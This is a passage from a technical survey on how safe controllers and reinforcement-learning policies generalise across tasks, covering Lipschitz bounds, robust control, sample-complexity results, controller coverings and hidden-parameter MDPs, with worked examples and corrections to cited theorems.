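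### Disturbance rejection as a model of safety

Slutzky and colleagues distinguish two kinds of safety. Risk avoidance means staying out of known dangerous states, such as a restricted area for a drone. Risk handling means limiting the damage when something goes wrong, such as a gust of wind or a phishing attack on a software agent. H-infinity control models only risk handling, and they list the lack of risk avoidance as a limitation of their theory.

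This form of robust control also assumes that the adversary has limited energy but can coordinate it perfectly over time, and that the cost of a bad outcome grows smoothly with the size of the deviation. No state is forbidden, so even under the most robust controller, a large enough disturbance can push the system to any state that disturbances can reach. The protection may also be modest. In the example with a = 0.25 and q = 0.1, the robust gain lowers the worst ratio from 0.168 to 0.151 but raises the average cost under random noise from 0.106 to 0.119.

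Some other safety requirements make part of the map flatter. Suppose a rule limits the size of the gain to 0.05 in the same system. The best permitted gain then equals the ordinary gain up to q ≈ 0.24 and is constant for larger q, so the Lipschitz constant stays at 0.27.

A forbidden region can have the opposite effect. If a drone has to fly around a tower to reach a target directly behind it, the routes to the left and right are equally good. Moving the target slightly to one side makes one route better, so the best controller jumps, as it does when two actions tie in a discounted problem. Without the tower, the drone would fly straight and its route would change gradually with the target. This jump is worse than anything in the one-dimensional robust example, but Theorem 1 does not cover it.

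For language-model agents, safety has often meant refusing unsafe requests. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, describe how practitioners applied the method of training chatbots to refuse unsafe inputs to agents that move money, delete records and send messages. An agent that refuses every request of some kind responds identically to all of them, so its map is flat within that group of tasks and jumps at the boundary. The difficulty of learning this depends mainly on how complicated the boundary is, which a Lipschitz constant does not measure.

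Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge further limits of the theory. Only the state cost Q varies between tasks. The learner imitates a teacher and never learns from its own interaction with the environment. It is also given the exact correct gain for every training task, so the theory leaves out errors from having too few examples per task.

They conclude that safety can fail to generalise across tasks because of an inherent property of safety, as well as limitations of training. In one dimension, the exact constants support this for the strictest form of disturbance rejection, since the robust gain is unique and its maximum slope is always more than twice that of the gain without the safety requirement. In several dimensions, part of the steepness comes from the choice among equally robust controllers, and a lenient level of disturbance rejection may not make the map any steeper.

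## Learning the map from a finite set of tasks

A learner is given the correct controller for finitely many tasks and must infer the controller for the others. The Lipschitz constant limits its error between training tasks, and this limit gives the number of training tasks needed for a desired accuracy. This number is a worst case over all maps with the same constant, so a particular learner may need far fewer tasks for a particular map.

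### Error on an unseen task

Let f be the true task-to-controller map, with Lipschitz constant L, and f̂ the learned map, with constant L̂. Take an unseen task θ and let θᵢ be the nearest training task. The triangle inequality gives

d(f̂(θ), f(θ)) ≤ d(f̂(θ), f̂(θᵢ)) + d(f̂(θᵢ), f(θᵢ)) + d(f(θᵢ), f(θ))

≤ (error on θᵢ) + (L + L̂)·d(θ, θᵢ).

Between θ and the training task θᵢ, the learned controller changes by at most L̂ times the distance between the two tasks, and the correct controller changes by at most L times that distance. The error at θ is therefore at most the training error at θᵢ plus (L̂ + L) times the distance. If both constants are 0.267, the training error is 0.002 and the nearest training task is 0.01 away, the error is at most about 0.0073.

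A low L̂ makes the second term smaller, but if L̂ is too low, the learned map cannot fit a steep true map and the training error rises. With a high L̂, the learned map can fit the training tasks perfectly but can also vary widely between them.

### How many tasks a tolerance requires

Suppose the task is a number q from 0 to 1. If we divide this range into n equal intervals and train on the midpoint of each, every task is within 1/(2n) of a training task. A simple learner copies the gain of the nearest training task. Its output is constant within each interval, so L̂ is 0 there and the error is at most L/(2n). To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, we therefore need n ≥ 50L.

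For a = 0.25 and b = r = 1, the ordinary regulator has L = 0.267 and the robust controller has L = 1.333, so the counts are 14 and 67. If the learned map is as steep as the true one, the bound doubles and the counts become 27 and 134.

If the only assumption about the map is that L is 0.267, no learner can guarantee the same tolerance with fewer than 14 tasks. Suppose the gain is zero on every training task. Between these tasks, the true gain could rise with slope L or fall with slope −L, and both maps would fit the training data. Some task is at least 1/(2n) from all n training tasks, and any answer there is wrong by at least L/(2n) for one of the two maps. *Approximation of Functions* (2026) uses Lipschitz functions of one variable to introduce this way of judging an algorithm, which compares its worst-case error with the lowest that any algorithm could achieve from the same samples.

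If the distance between two tasks is their largest difference in any parameter, the grid needs n tasks along each axis, or nᵈ in total for d parameters. With three parameters, the flatter map requires 14³ = 2,744 tasks and the steeper one 67³ = 300,763. If the fivefold gap held in every direction, the steeper map would need about 5ᵈ times as many tasks as the flatter one. For a symmetric four-by-four cost matrix, which has ten free entries, that factor is nearly ten million.

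That condition is strong. If the map is five times as steep in only one direction, the number of tasks needed rises only fivefold. *A Lipschitz Matrix for Parameter Reduction in Computational Science* (2019) replaces the single constant with a matrix that records how steep a function can be in each direction. It shows that the minimum number of samples needed in the worst case is a covering number, the smallest number of balls that cover the suitably stretched domain. A map that depends on only two of ten parameters then needs 67² = 4,489 tasks instead of 67¹⁰. The theorem of Slutzky and colleagues gives a lower bound on the robust map's slope in only one well-aligned direction, so it does not establish a factor of 5ᵈ.

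### What the learning theory proves

The nearest-task bound covers every unseen task, but learning theory often deals with the average error on tasks drawn at random. The older results on which Slutzky and colleagues rely include the journal version of a paper by Xu and Mannor (2010), *Robustness and Generalization*. (Huan Xu is not the Xu who wrote *The Policy Cliff*.)

They call a learning algorithm (K, ε)-robust if the set of possible examples splits into K cells such that the loss on a training example differs by at most ε from the loss on any other example in its cell. This property is unrelated to robust control. If the n training examples are independent and no loss exceeds B, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average loss on new examples differs from the average training loss by at most

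ε + B·√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n).

The square root accounts for the chance that a random sample puts too many examples in some cells and too few in others.

For our one-dimensional tasks, the cells can be K equal intervals, which gives ε = (L + L̂)/K. Suppose the learned map is as steep as the true one and no error in the gain exceeds 0.25. Even with the best choice of K, keeping the bound below 0.01 with 95% probability takes about 320,000 random tasks for the ordinary regulator and 1.57 million for the robust controller. The robust controller again needs about five times as many tasks, but if the tasks are evenly spaced, 27 are enough for the ordinary regulator and 134 for the robust controller at the same tolerance.

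This theorem bounds the gap between training error and test error, so a small bound does not imply a small error. In one of Xu and Mannor's examples, linear regression with slopes of size at most c, ε is proportional to c + 1 and does not depend on how steep the true map is. If the true slope is 1,000, a learner restricted to slopes of at most 1 still has a small gap, because it has large errors on both training tasks and new tasks.

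*Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that a model can generalise well even if the algorithm that produced it is not robust. Xu and Mannor prove that a weaker form of robustness is both necessary and sufficient for generalisation with many samples, but a large Lipschitz constant does not rule out this weaker form.

A second group of results gives the best rate that any learner can guarantee when the examples are noisy, for instance because the teacher is a person. *Multi-Observation Regression* (2018) derives this rate from Stone's 1982 work. For Lipschitz functions of d variables, the lowest achievable mean squared error falls as n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the number of examples. Halving the typical error therefore takes 8 times as many examples in one dimension and 4,096 times as many in ten.

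To reach an error e, the learner needs cells of width about e/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant, and about σ²/e² examples in each cell to average out noise of variance σ². The total number of examples is proportional to Lᵈ, so a map that is five times as steep in every direction again requires 5ᵈ times as many.

These lower bounds show that every learner does this badly on some map with constant L. A learner may do much better on the map it has to learn. With a larger L, the guarantee has to cover more maps, but any given map is no harder to learn.

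Further assumptions can also remove the exponential dependence on d. *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025) considers inputs from log-concave distributions, a class that includes the Gaussians. For a fixed accuracy, the number of examples needed then grows only polynomially with the dimension, whereas nearest-neighbour methods need exponentially many. *Near-optimal Delta-convex Estimation of Lipschitz Functions* (Balázs, 2025) gives an estimator whose error rate depends on the data's intrinsic dimension. If cost matrices have ten entries but vary in only two ways in practice, the relevant d is two. The estimator also does not require the true Lipschitz constant to be known.

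### Steep maps that are easy to learn

The two gain maps with a = 0.25 can require far fewer training tasks than the worst case if the designer knows where the gain changes and places the tasks there. The robust gain moves from 0 to −0.25, and each copied gain covers a range of 0.02, so 13 tasks are enough. The ordinary gain moves from 0 to −0.127 and needs 7.

A learner that draws straight lines between evenly spaced training tasks does even better on the ordinary map. With three tasks, at 0, 0.5 and 1, its error never exceeds 0.0093. The robust map consists of two straight pieces that meet at q = 0.1875. The learner can reproduce this map exactly from three tasks if one of them is at the kink, but guaranteeing the tolerance wherever the kink lies requires 35 tasks.

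| Learner | Tasks for the ordinary map | Tasks for the robust map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the nearest of evenly spaced tasks | 14 | 67 |
| Copies the nearest of well-placed tasks | 7 | 13 |
| Draws lines between evenly spaced tasks | 3 | up to 35 |

The safety requirement makes learning harder in every row, by a factor of about 2 to 12. In the last row, the difficulty comes from the kink in the robust gain rather than its steep slope. If the gain kept that slope over the whole range, two tasks would be enough.

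The number of tasks a learner needs depends on the kind of map it fits as well as on the Lipschitz constant L. Suppose the correct gain is k = −1,000q for q between 0 and 1, so L = 1,000. A learner that copies the nearest task needs 50,000 tasks for a tolerance of 0.01. One that fits a straight line recovers the map exactly from any two tasks, however steep the slope. With d task parameters, it needs d + 1 tasks in general position. The map k = 0.1·sin(10q) has a Lipschitz constant of only 1, but every straight line misses it by at least 0.1 somewhere in the same range, so a linear learner cannot meet the tolerance no matter how many tasks it sees.

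To predict generalisation, we therefore also need information about the learner. One option is a norm that measures a map's size by what the learner penalises. If a linear learner penalises large weights, a slope of 1,000 does make learning harder, because the penalty shrinks the fitted slope towards zero. For a neural network, the natural analogue is the size of the smallest weights that reproduce the map. The map's Lipschitz constant does not determine that size.

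Knowing the map's structure can help even more. If a building's rooms exchange no heat and each room's gain depends only on that room's cost, a learner that knows this can learn all the gains from 67 tasks, because each task sets every room's cost at once. A learner that treats the building as one unknown map would need 67 tasks for every combination of the other rooms' costs.

The map can also become easier to learn if the task is represented differently. The square-root controller at marginal stability has no finite Lipschitz constant in q, but if the learner receives √q instead, the gain is nearly linear in that input when q is small. Slutzky and colleagues suggest learning representations that simplify the relationship between tasks and safe behaviour.

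### Covering tasks with controllers that are good enough

An error of 0.01 in the gain may greatly increase the cost of one task and have little effect on another. Preiss and Sukhatme therefore measure closeness by cost in *Suboptimal coverings for continuous spaces of control tasks* (2021). They choose an acceptable cost ratio, such as 2, and seek the smallest set of fixed controllers that includes, for every task, at least one whose cost on that task is no more than that ratio times the optimum.

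This drastically changes the number of controllers needed. For the ordinary regulator with a = 0.25, applying no control costs at most 3.4% more than the optimum for every q up to 1, so one controller covers all the tasks at a cost ratio of 1.05. The robust problem is still harder, but it needs only three gains, for example 0, −0.075 and −0.25, for the same 5% tolerance if we judge controllers by their worst ratio of cost to disturbance energy.

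Preiss and Sukhatme prove their main result for a one-dimensional system in continuous time, dx/dt = ax + bu, with cost x² + u² and a > 0. The tasks differ in the actuator strength b, which lies between 1/S and 1. The number of controllers needed grows at most in proportion to log S if the accepted cost ratio is at least (2a + 1)/(2a). For a = 1 and a ratio of at least 1.5, they prove that it also grows at least in proportion to log S.

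The logarithm arises because a weaker actuator needs a proportionally larger gain. If one gain handles every b from 0.2 to 1, a gain about five times as large handles 0.04 to 0.2, and so on. For a = 1 and a cost ratio of 2, a direct calculation gives three controllers for S = 100 and six for S = 10,000. The Lipschitz constant of the map from b to the optimal gain is about 2S², which is 20,000 for S = 100 and 200 million for S = 10,000. For S = 100, copying the gain from the nearest of a set of evenly spaced tasks would take about a million tasks to get within 0.01 of the optimal gain.

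The result does not carry over to tasks that differ in the cost matrix. Preiss and Sukhatme leave Q fixed because a change of coordinates turns any positive definite Q into the identity. But the change depends on the task, so one shared gain in the old coordinates becomes many different gains in the new ones. With a = b = r = 1, each task with q between 0.0001 and 1 is equivalent to one with q = 1 and b between 0.01 and 1. Yet a single gain of −2.2 gives a cost within 1% of the optimum for all these values of q.

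For systems with several dimensions, Preiss and Sukhatme report experiments but no theorem. They linearise a quadcopter around hovering and vary how strongly it responds to thrust, roll, pitch and yaw commands. They divide the range of each strength into cells, each larger than the last by a constant factor, and compute one controller per cell. They then refine the grid until every controller's cost is at most twice the optimal cost throughout its cell. The results show roughly logarithmic growth, but they do not rule out (log S)ᵈ, which would again be exponential in the number of parameters.

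With S = 10, a grid of four cells per parameter, or 256 controllers, was fine enough. Among the corner cells they examined, the worst cost ratio was close to 2 where the actuators were weak but only about 1.4 where they were strong. A better cover could therefore use fewer controllers.

A controller can also be near-optimal on tasks that are not close to each other. In a two-dimensional system, one controller's cost was within 5% of optimal on two separate regions of tasks, but it did worse between them. A learner that used only the nearest tasks would not detect that the controller works in both regions.

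A finite set of policies can be nearly optimal for every task even if the optimal policy jumps, because in discounted problems using the policy from the other side of a jump loses little reward near it. *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks* (2025) uses a bound on this loss for rewards that are L-Lipschitz in a vector of task parameters. If two tasks' vectors differ by at most ε in every entry, using the optimal policy for one task on the other loses at most 2Lε/(1 − γ) over a long horizon. With one parameter between 0 and 1, L = 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, 20 policies are enough to keep the loss below 0.5 for every task.

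*Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization* (2026) names suboptimal coverings as the closest earlier work. Like that work, it compares tasks only by how much performance given controllers lose on them. It contrasts this approach with Cover-Rmax, which covers the task space with balls whose radius depends on known Lipschitz constants.

### A Lipschitz bound that guarantees a neural approximation

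If a network can compute the controller for any task, a finite list of controllers is unnecessary. *Families of Control-Cost-Parametrized Inverse-Optimal Universal Stabilizers* (Krstić and Bhan, 2026) proves that a network can do this for a nonlinear control problem in which the task is a function φ(s), the cost of an action of size s. The user can choose any φ with φ(0) = 0 and a slope that rises from zero without limit.

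Their construction starts from a nominal controller u₀(x) that already stabilises the system, and rescales its actions. First compute

D(s) = s − φ(s)/φ′(s),

then invert this function to get the "expander" E. The new controller acts in the same direction as u₀, but with size E(|u₀(x)|). For φ(s) = s², D(s) is s/2, so E(s) = 2s and every action doubles. For φ(s) = s⁴, which makes large actions relatively more expensive, the factor is only 4/3.

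The new controller is exactly optimal for a total cost whose action term is φ times a state-dependent weight. The construction determines both this weight and the state cost, so the user cannot choose them. The task-to-controller map is therefore narrower than in the linear-quadratic regulator, where the user chooses the state cost freely.

To bound the map from φ to E, Krstić and Bhan consider a compact family of cost functions on a range of action sizes that excludes zero. They assume three positive constants such that, throughout this range, every φ in the family satisfies

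φ ≤ C, φ′ ≥ μ and φφ″/(φ′)² ≥ m.

Then, with ‖·‖ for the largest absolute value over the relevant range,

‖E₁ − E₂‖ ≤ (1/(μm)) · (‖φ₁ − φ₂‖ + (C/μ)·‖φ₁′ − φ₂′‖).

The proof bounds the slope of the inverse of D and does not use a contraction. The slope of D is φφ″/(φ′)², and if it is at least m, the inverse has a slope of at most 1/m. The conditions on C and μ limit how much D changes when φ changes. The distance between tasks has to include the slopes φ′, since two cost functions can be close in value everywhere and still have very different slopes.

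This bound can be as loose as the one for the regulator. For actions between 1 and 2, changing the cost from s² to s^2.2 changes E by at most 0.17, but the bound is 3.0. Doubling every action's cost doesn't change E, but the bound is still positive. As the lower end of the range approaches zero, the slope φ′ there also goes to zero and the bound becomes infinite.

Krstić and Bhan then conclude that for every ε above 0 there is a neural operator, a network that takes a function as input and returns another function, whose error stays below ε for the entire family. Their proof combines the Lipschitz bound with a universal approximation theorem. That theorem requires only that the map be continuous, so the size of the Lipschitz constant does not affect the conclusion. The result doesn't specify how large the network must be or how many cost functions it needs for training, and it doesn't show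 that training will find the right weights.

They also analyse the case where the network's actions are wrong by at most ε. If ε is small enough, the state still approaches the target and stays close to it. Over a time T, the cost, including a terminal penalty, exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times ε²T. This resembles the linear-quadratic regulator, where the extra cost grows with the square of a small error in the gain. They warn that the constant can be large where the weight on actions is high and φ curves sharply.

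The numerical test used a small network trained on 200 pairs of cost functions and expanders for a simulated unicycle. All the cost functions came from one formula with a single parameter, which ranged from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴, so the tasks formed a one-dimensional set. The network's relative mean squared error on validation data was 0.15. Taken literally, this means a typical error of nearly 40% of the expander's size, whereas the theorem allows arbitrarily small error.

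In the reported simulation, the unicycle's path was visually indistinguishable from the one under the exact controller. But the simulation covered only one starting position and one cost function, and the nominal controller also reached the target. The result is therefore stronger evidence that this system tolerates errors in the expander than that the network learned the map accurately.

### One controller for all tasks

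The simplest alternative is to use the same controller for every task, which gives the learned map a Lipschitz constant of 0. If every task lies within a distance ρ of some central task, the central task's optimal gain differs from each task's optimal gain by at most Lρ, so this approach works well when the true map's Lipschitz constant L is small.

*Multitask LQG Control* (Toso, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) studies such a shared controller for linear systems with noisy, incomplete measurements. The tasks differ in dynamics and noise as well as cost. The controller bases each action on a record of recent measurements and actions, and training reduces its average cost over the training tasks.

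The shared controller's cost exceeds each training task's own optimum by at most an amount proportional to the tasks' heterogeneity, which measures how strongly the tasks pull the controller in different directions during training. More data per task does not remove this term. But when the learner has to estimate these directions from trial runs, pooling N tasks reduces the estimation error in proportion to 1/√N.

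For unseen tasks, Toso and colleagues compare the controller's expected cost with its average cost on N_val separate validation tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ − δ′, the difference is at most

(J_max + μ·b)·√(ln(4/(δ + δ′))/(2N_val)).

Here J_max is the highest optimal cost among the training tasks, b is their largest heterogeneity, and μ converts heterogeneity into cost. With 50 validation tasks and a total failure probability of 5%, the bound is 21% of the factor in front of the root. Reducing it to 1% of that factor takes about 22,000 validation tasks.

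This bound concerns how accurately a validation set measures performance, so it does not include the number of training tasks. It doesn't show that good performance on training tasks carries over to new ones. The factor in front also comes from the training tasks, so it is informative only if unseen tasks are not much costlier or more varied.

The theorem also assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the controller stabilises every task that could occur. Without this or a similar assumption, a single unstable task could make the expected cost infinite. Stabilising every task may be the hardest part of generalisation for a shared controller, and Toso and colleagues leave open which conditions on the tasks would guarantee it.

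The main experiment used 100 versions of a cart balancing a pole to train one controller and 50 others to test it. The masses, the pole length and the cost weights all varied by at most 5% around their central values. The average cost above the optimum stayed similar for training and test tasks throughout training. A second experiment with an inverted pendulum varied the length by up to 17% and gave similar results. Both experiments support using a shared controller for small variations between machines of the same type, but neither includes tasks with substantially different goals.

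## Changed dynamics and misjudged task parameters

In most of the tasks so far, only the goal varied. Often the way the world responds varies too, as when a robot picks up a heavier load or a doctor treats a patient whose body breaks down a drug unusually slowly. The task specification θ then includes a mass or a drug clearance rate, which the agent usually has to estimate from the responses it observes. A small error in that estimate can reduce performance far more than an equally small error in the reward, because one wrong transition can affect all later rewards.

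### Why the horizon counts twice

Suppose a discounted decision process has rewards between 0 and R_max, and its transition probabilities change from P to P′. Suppose also that for every state and action, the two distributions over next states are at most δ apart in total variation. For a fixed table of values, the output of the Bellman operator then changes by the discount factor γ times the difference between the average next-state values under P and P′. This difference is at most δ times the gap between the highest and lowest values in the table.

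The proof of the fixed-point bound needs M at only one table, the solution for the other task. The values in that table lie between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), so M is at most γ·R_max/(1 − γ) per unit of δ, and

‖U_P − U_P′‖∞ ≤ γ·R_max·δ/(1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from feedback through the operator, as it does when the reward changes. The other arises because a single bad transition can eliminate all future reward.

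Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 per step while it works. If it never breaks, its value is 1/(1 − γ). If it breaks for good with probability p after each step, its value is 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). The table compares a breakdown risk of p = 0.001 with a reward lower by 0.001.

| Discount factor γ | Loss from the lower reward | Loss from the breakdown risk | Bound on the loss from breakdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
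| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.089 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 500 | 999 |

The bound is this accurate at the lower discount factors only because breakdowns are permanent. If a broken machine had a 10% chance of repair at each step, the values of the working and broken states at γ = 0.99 would differ by about 9 instead of 100, and the loss would fall from 9.0 to 0.90. The second factor represents the gap in value between states, which is as large as 1/(1 − γ) only if some transitions do lasting damage.

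### Carrying values over from earlier tasks

A bound that covers all states at once ignores where two tasks differ. Lecarpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, define a distance between tasks separately for each state and action. Let V_old be the optimal state values in a task that the agent has already solved. The immediate difference between the old task and a new one is

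D(s, a) = |R(s, a) − R_old(s, a)| + γ·Σ |P(s′|s, a) − P_old(s′|s, a)|·V_old(s′), with the sum over next states s′.

The full distance d also counts differences that the agent may meet later:

d(s, a) = D(s, a) + γ·E[max over a′ of d(s′, a′)],

where s′ follows the new task's transitions. This is a Bellman equation with D in place of the reward, so it has a unique solution. The optimal action values in the two tasks differ by at most d(s, a). If the old machine has a breakdown risk of 0.001 and the new one has none, d for the working machine is 9.01 at γ = 0.99, which is exactly the change in value.

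The method uses this distance to reduce exploration. A learner called RMax treats every action it has not tried enough as if it led to the highest possible value, for example 100. If an action was worth 40 in the old task and d is at most 15, its value in the new task is at most 55, so the learner can skip it once it has found an action worth 60. The new task's transitions are unknown, so the learner needs a limit on how much tasks can differ, either from prior knowledge or estimated from earlier tasks. If that limit is too low, the learner may skip the best action.

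### Acting on an estimated parameter

To use the distance d, the agent must be able to compare models state by state. In *Performance Bounds for Model and Policy Transfer in Hidden-Parameter MDPs*, Fu, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead describe all differences between tasks with a few hidden numbers θ, such as masses or wind directions. A network called a context encoder estimates θ from a short record of states, actions and rewards. In model transfer, the agent feeds the estimate into a learned simulator and uses the simulator to compute a policy. In policy transfer, it feeds the estimate directly into a policy trained on many tasks.

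Their analysis measures changes in the next state by the Wasserstein-1 distance W1, since total variation ignores how far apart two states are. Write r_s, r_a and r_θ for the Lipschitz constants of the reward in the state, the action and the hidden parameter, and p_s, p_a and p_θ for those of the transitions. If γ·p_s is below 1, the optimal values are Lipschitz in the state, with constant

L_V = r_s/(1 − γ·p_s).

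For an arbitrary policy with Lipschitz constant L_π in the state, the condition becomes γ(p_s + L_π·p_a) < 1. The optimal values are then also Lipschitz in θ, with constant at most (r_θ + γ·p_θ·L_V)/(1 − γ). If one step preserves distances between states, then p_s = 1 and L_V contributes the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

Suppose the estimate of θ is wrong by at most ε, while the simulator and the trained policy are otherwise perfect. Fu and colleagues bound the regret, which is the loss compared with knowing θ, by

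- (r_θ + γ·p_θ·L_V)·ε/(1 − γ) for model transfer, and
- γ·L·(r_a + γ·p_a·L_V)·ε/(1 − γ) for policy transfer.

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the task-to-controller map, meaning the policy as a function of θ. It appears only in the bound for policy transfer.

Both bounds need a correction. The proof for model transfer compares the best values attainable under the true and the estimated θ, not the loss from acting on the wrong estimate. Suppose there is one state, the action a lies between −1 and 1, the reward is 1 + θa, and γ is 0.99. If θ is 0.01 and the estimate is −0.001, the agent chooses −1 instead of 1 and loses 2 in total discounted reward, more than the bound of 1.1. Doubling the bound makes it valid, by the same argument as for changed rewards. Fu and colleagues use an example to show that the bound is tight, but it has only one action, so the agent could not lose anything by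 misjudging θ.

The bound for policy transfer leaves out the first action, so it is zero at γ = 0 even though a wrong action still lowers the reward. Removing the leading factor of γ corrects the bound.

Given the same single estimate of θ, a perfect simulator and a perfect trained policy both produce the optimal policy for that estimate, so the two methods behave identically and each corrected bound applies to both. The bounds therefore do not support Fu and colleagues' conclusion that policy transfer should be more robust if different actions have similar effects, and model transfer if neighbouring states have similar dynamics. In the example with reward 1 + θa, the optimal action jumps at θ = 0, so L is infinite and the second bound places no limit on the loss, but the corrected first bound still limits it to 2.2. Any difference between the methods must come from errors in the learned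 simulator or policy, which the analysis excludes.

### Experiments with a hidden goal and a hidden wind

Fu and colleagues tested their predictions on a simulated ball that had to reach a target. The direction of the target was hidden in one environment, while in the other the target was fixed and the direction of the wind was hidden. The agent explored for one episode, estimated the hidden parameter, and kept that estimate from then on.

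If the target is at distance g, the step size is v and the discount factor is γ, the paper's constants for the hidden target are 2g/(1 − γ) for model transfer and γ(1 + γ)vg/(1 − γ)² for policy transfer. The plotted values correspond to a γ of about 0.6, which gives 5g and 6vg. At γ = 0.99, the same formulas would give 200g and about 19,700vg.

Almost all the measured returns fell when the calculated constant rose, as predicted. A more distant target could also lower returns for reasons unrelated to error in estimating the hidden parameter. To check this, Fu and colleagues repeated some runs with more data for the estimate, and the returns then depended less on g and v. This suggests that estimation error caused much of the decline. The comparison between theory and experiment covers only the direction of the trend, because a bound on the regret does not predict the return.

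Another test used a planner that simulates many random action sequences and picks the best. After n steps, an error of ε in the parameter can shift the predicted state by up to p_θ·ε·(1 + p_s + ... + p_s^(n−1)). In the windy environment, p_s is a multiplier m, which the researchers varied from 1.1 to 1.5. This raises the sum in parentheses from 9.5 to 32 for seven steps, and returns fell as m increased.

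For an infinite horizon, γ must be below 0.91 when m = 1.1 and below 0.67 when m = 1.5. Fu and colleagues point out that a finite horizon removes this condition. But L_V can still be very large. With γ = 0.99, p_s = 1.1 and 100 steps, it is about 57,000 times r_s.

### Extrapolating from one training task

These methods learn from many tasks, whereas Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, study an agent that trains on a single task θ₀, which they call a context. The agent observes θ rather than estimating it. It is also given information about how the next state and the reward would change if θ changed slightly, for instance from known equations of motion.

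The method uses each recorded step to create an artificial step for a nearby task θ₀ + Δ. It shifts the recorded next state by its derivative with respect to θ times Δ, and adjusts the reward in the same way, including the effect of the shifted next state. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains on these artificial steps.

In the simplest environment, the next state is s + a + θ and the reward is the inner product of the next state with θ. Training takes place at θ₀ = 0. For Δ = (0.1, 0), the artificial next state is exact, but the artificial reward is too low by |Δ|² = 0.01. Over ten steps, the reward error adds up to 0.1, compared with an optimal average return of 6.05. Doubling Δ would quadruple the error.

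Chapman and colleagues prove that the error in a given policy's action values is also proportional to |Δ|², if the rewards and transitions are smooth enough in θ. Their main theorem first bounds the effect of any change in rewards and transitions. If rewards change by at most δ_R and next-state distributions by at most δ_P in Wasserstein distance, a fixed policy's action values change by at most

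(1/(1 − γ)) · (δ_R + γ(1 + L_π)·δ_P·C/(1 − γ·max(1, L_P(1 + L_π)))).

C is the larger of the reward's maximum absolute value and its Lipschitz constant, and L_P is the Lipschitz constant of the transitions in the state and action together. The second denominator is at most 1 − γ, so the bound again grows at least as fast as the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

The theorem requires γ·L_P·(1 + L_π) < 1. Le Lan and colleagues show that values are Lipschitz in the state under the same condition. L_P(1 + L_π) must be below 1.11 for γ = 0.9 and below 1.0101 for γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, if L_P is 1, the policy may change its action by only about 0.01 when the state changes by 1. If L_π is 1 at the same γ, every step must shrink distances by almost half.

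Chapman and colleagues use γ = 0.99 in five of their six continuous environments. One of them is a pendulum with a time step of 0.02 seconds. Small deviations from upright grow by about 3.5% per step under the training parameters, so even a policy that ignores the state would need γ below 0.967, whatever norm is used on the states.

The condition is stricter than necessary because it adds the policy's effect to that of the dynamics even when the two cancel. In the system s′ = 1.1s + u with the policy u = −0.6s, each step halves the state, so the values are Lipschitz for every γ below 1. But L_P(1 + L_π) is 1.76, so the theorem requires γ below 0.57. The explicit bound for the linear-quadratic regulator was loose for the same reason.

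For random transitions, Chapman and colleagues impose an even stricter condition, but the total-variation bound at the start of this section does not need it. Their experiment also shows that the condition is unnecessary. In it, an agent walks across a five-by-six grid beside a cliff and slips with probability θ. Because two distant squares can have no next square in common, their theorem requires γ below 0.25, however one measures distance between squares. At γ = 0.9, the error still grew almost exactly as the square of the change in θ for two reward functions.

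### Results on unseen tasks

In the continuous environments, Chapman and colleagues compared training on the original task alone, training with the artificial steps added, and training with real data collected from nearby tasks. They trained ten policies with each method and tested each policy on 64 episodes. The artificial and the real nearby tasks were both 0.1 away from the original.

| Environment and varied parameter | Training value | Result on other values |
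| --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum, target torque | 0 | Both kinds of nearby data beat the original task alone; artificial steps did much better than real data above 0.6 |
| Pendulum, mass | 1 | All similar up to about 1.6; the original task alone was best above that |
| Running robot, target speed | 2 | From 0 to 2, both kinds of nearby data gave returns close to those at the training speed; above 2.6 the original task alone was best |
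| Four-legged robot, target direction | 0 | Artificial steps matched real data in most directions but did worse between 3.5 and 5 radians |
| Cart with a pole, gravity | 10 | The original task alone was best |

Artificial data often worked about as well as real data from nearby tasks, which is useful if building those tasks is expensive. But a target speed of 0 is 2 away from the training speed, twenty times as far as the farthest task in the training data. The theorem covers only small changes, so it does not explain success at that distance. The network must have extrapolated well there, and the results at target speeds above 2.6 show that nearby data can also make extrapolation worse.

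The simplest environment gives the method an unusually large advantage. At θ₀ = 0 every reward is zero, so training only on this task gives an agent no basis for preferring one action over another. The optimal action is also discontinuous in θ at this task, because it depends on the signs of the entries of θ.

The method needs the derivatives of the dynamics, so it works only for systems with known equations or a suitable simulator. For example, it would not help a doctor who has no reliable model of how patients differ.

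### When the estimated task moves during training

When an agent has to estimate θ, its context encoder and policy usually learn in alternation, so each update of the encoder can change its description of the same task. The policy then acts differently even if its weights haven't changed. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scrutinize What We Ignore*, call this task representation shift and study it in agents that learn only from recorded data.

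Let z₁ and z₂ be the task descriptions before and after an encoder update, and z* the ideal description. Suppose the policy is L_z-Lipschitz in the description, and that the policy update alone would raise the return by G if the agent used z* throughout. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two updates together raise the return by at least

G − (2·R_max·L_z/(1 − γ)²) · (2|z₂ − z*| + |z₂ − z₁|),

averaged over tasks. With R_max = L_z = 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front is 20,000. Even if z₂ is ideal, a shift of 0.001 can cancel a gain of 20 on this bound, when the largest possible return is 100.

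The last term comes from the triangle inequality, although Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a penalty for the shift that earlier work ignored. The same argument gives a stronger bound with |z₁ − z*| + |z₂ − z*| in the second bracket and no separate term for the shift. If the encoder starts far from z* and moves straight to it, the update probably helps, even though the shift is large. The theorem therefore does not show that shift is harmful in itself.

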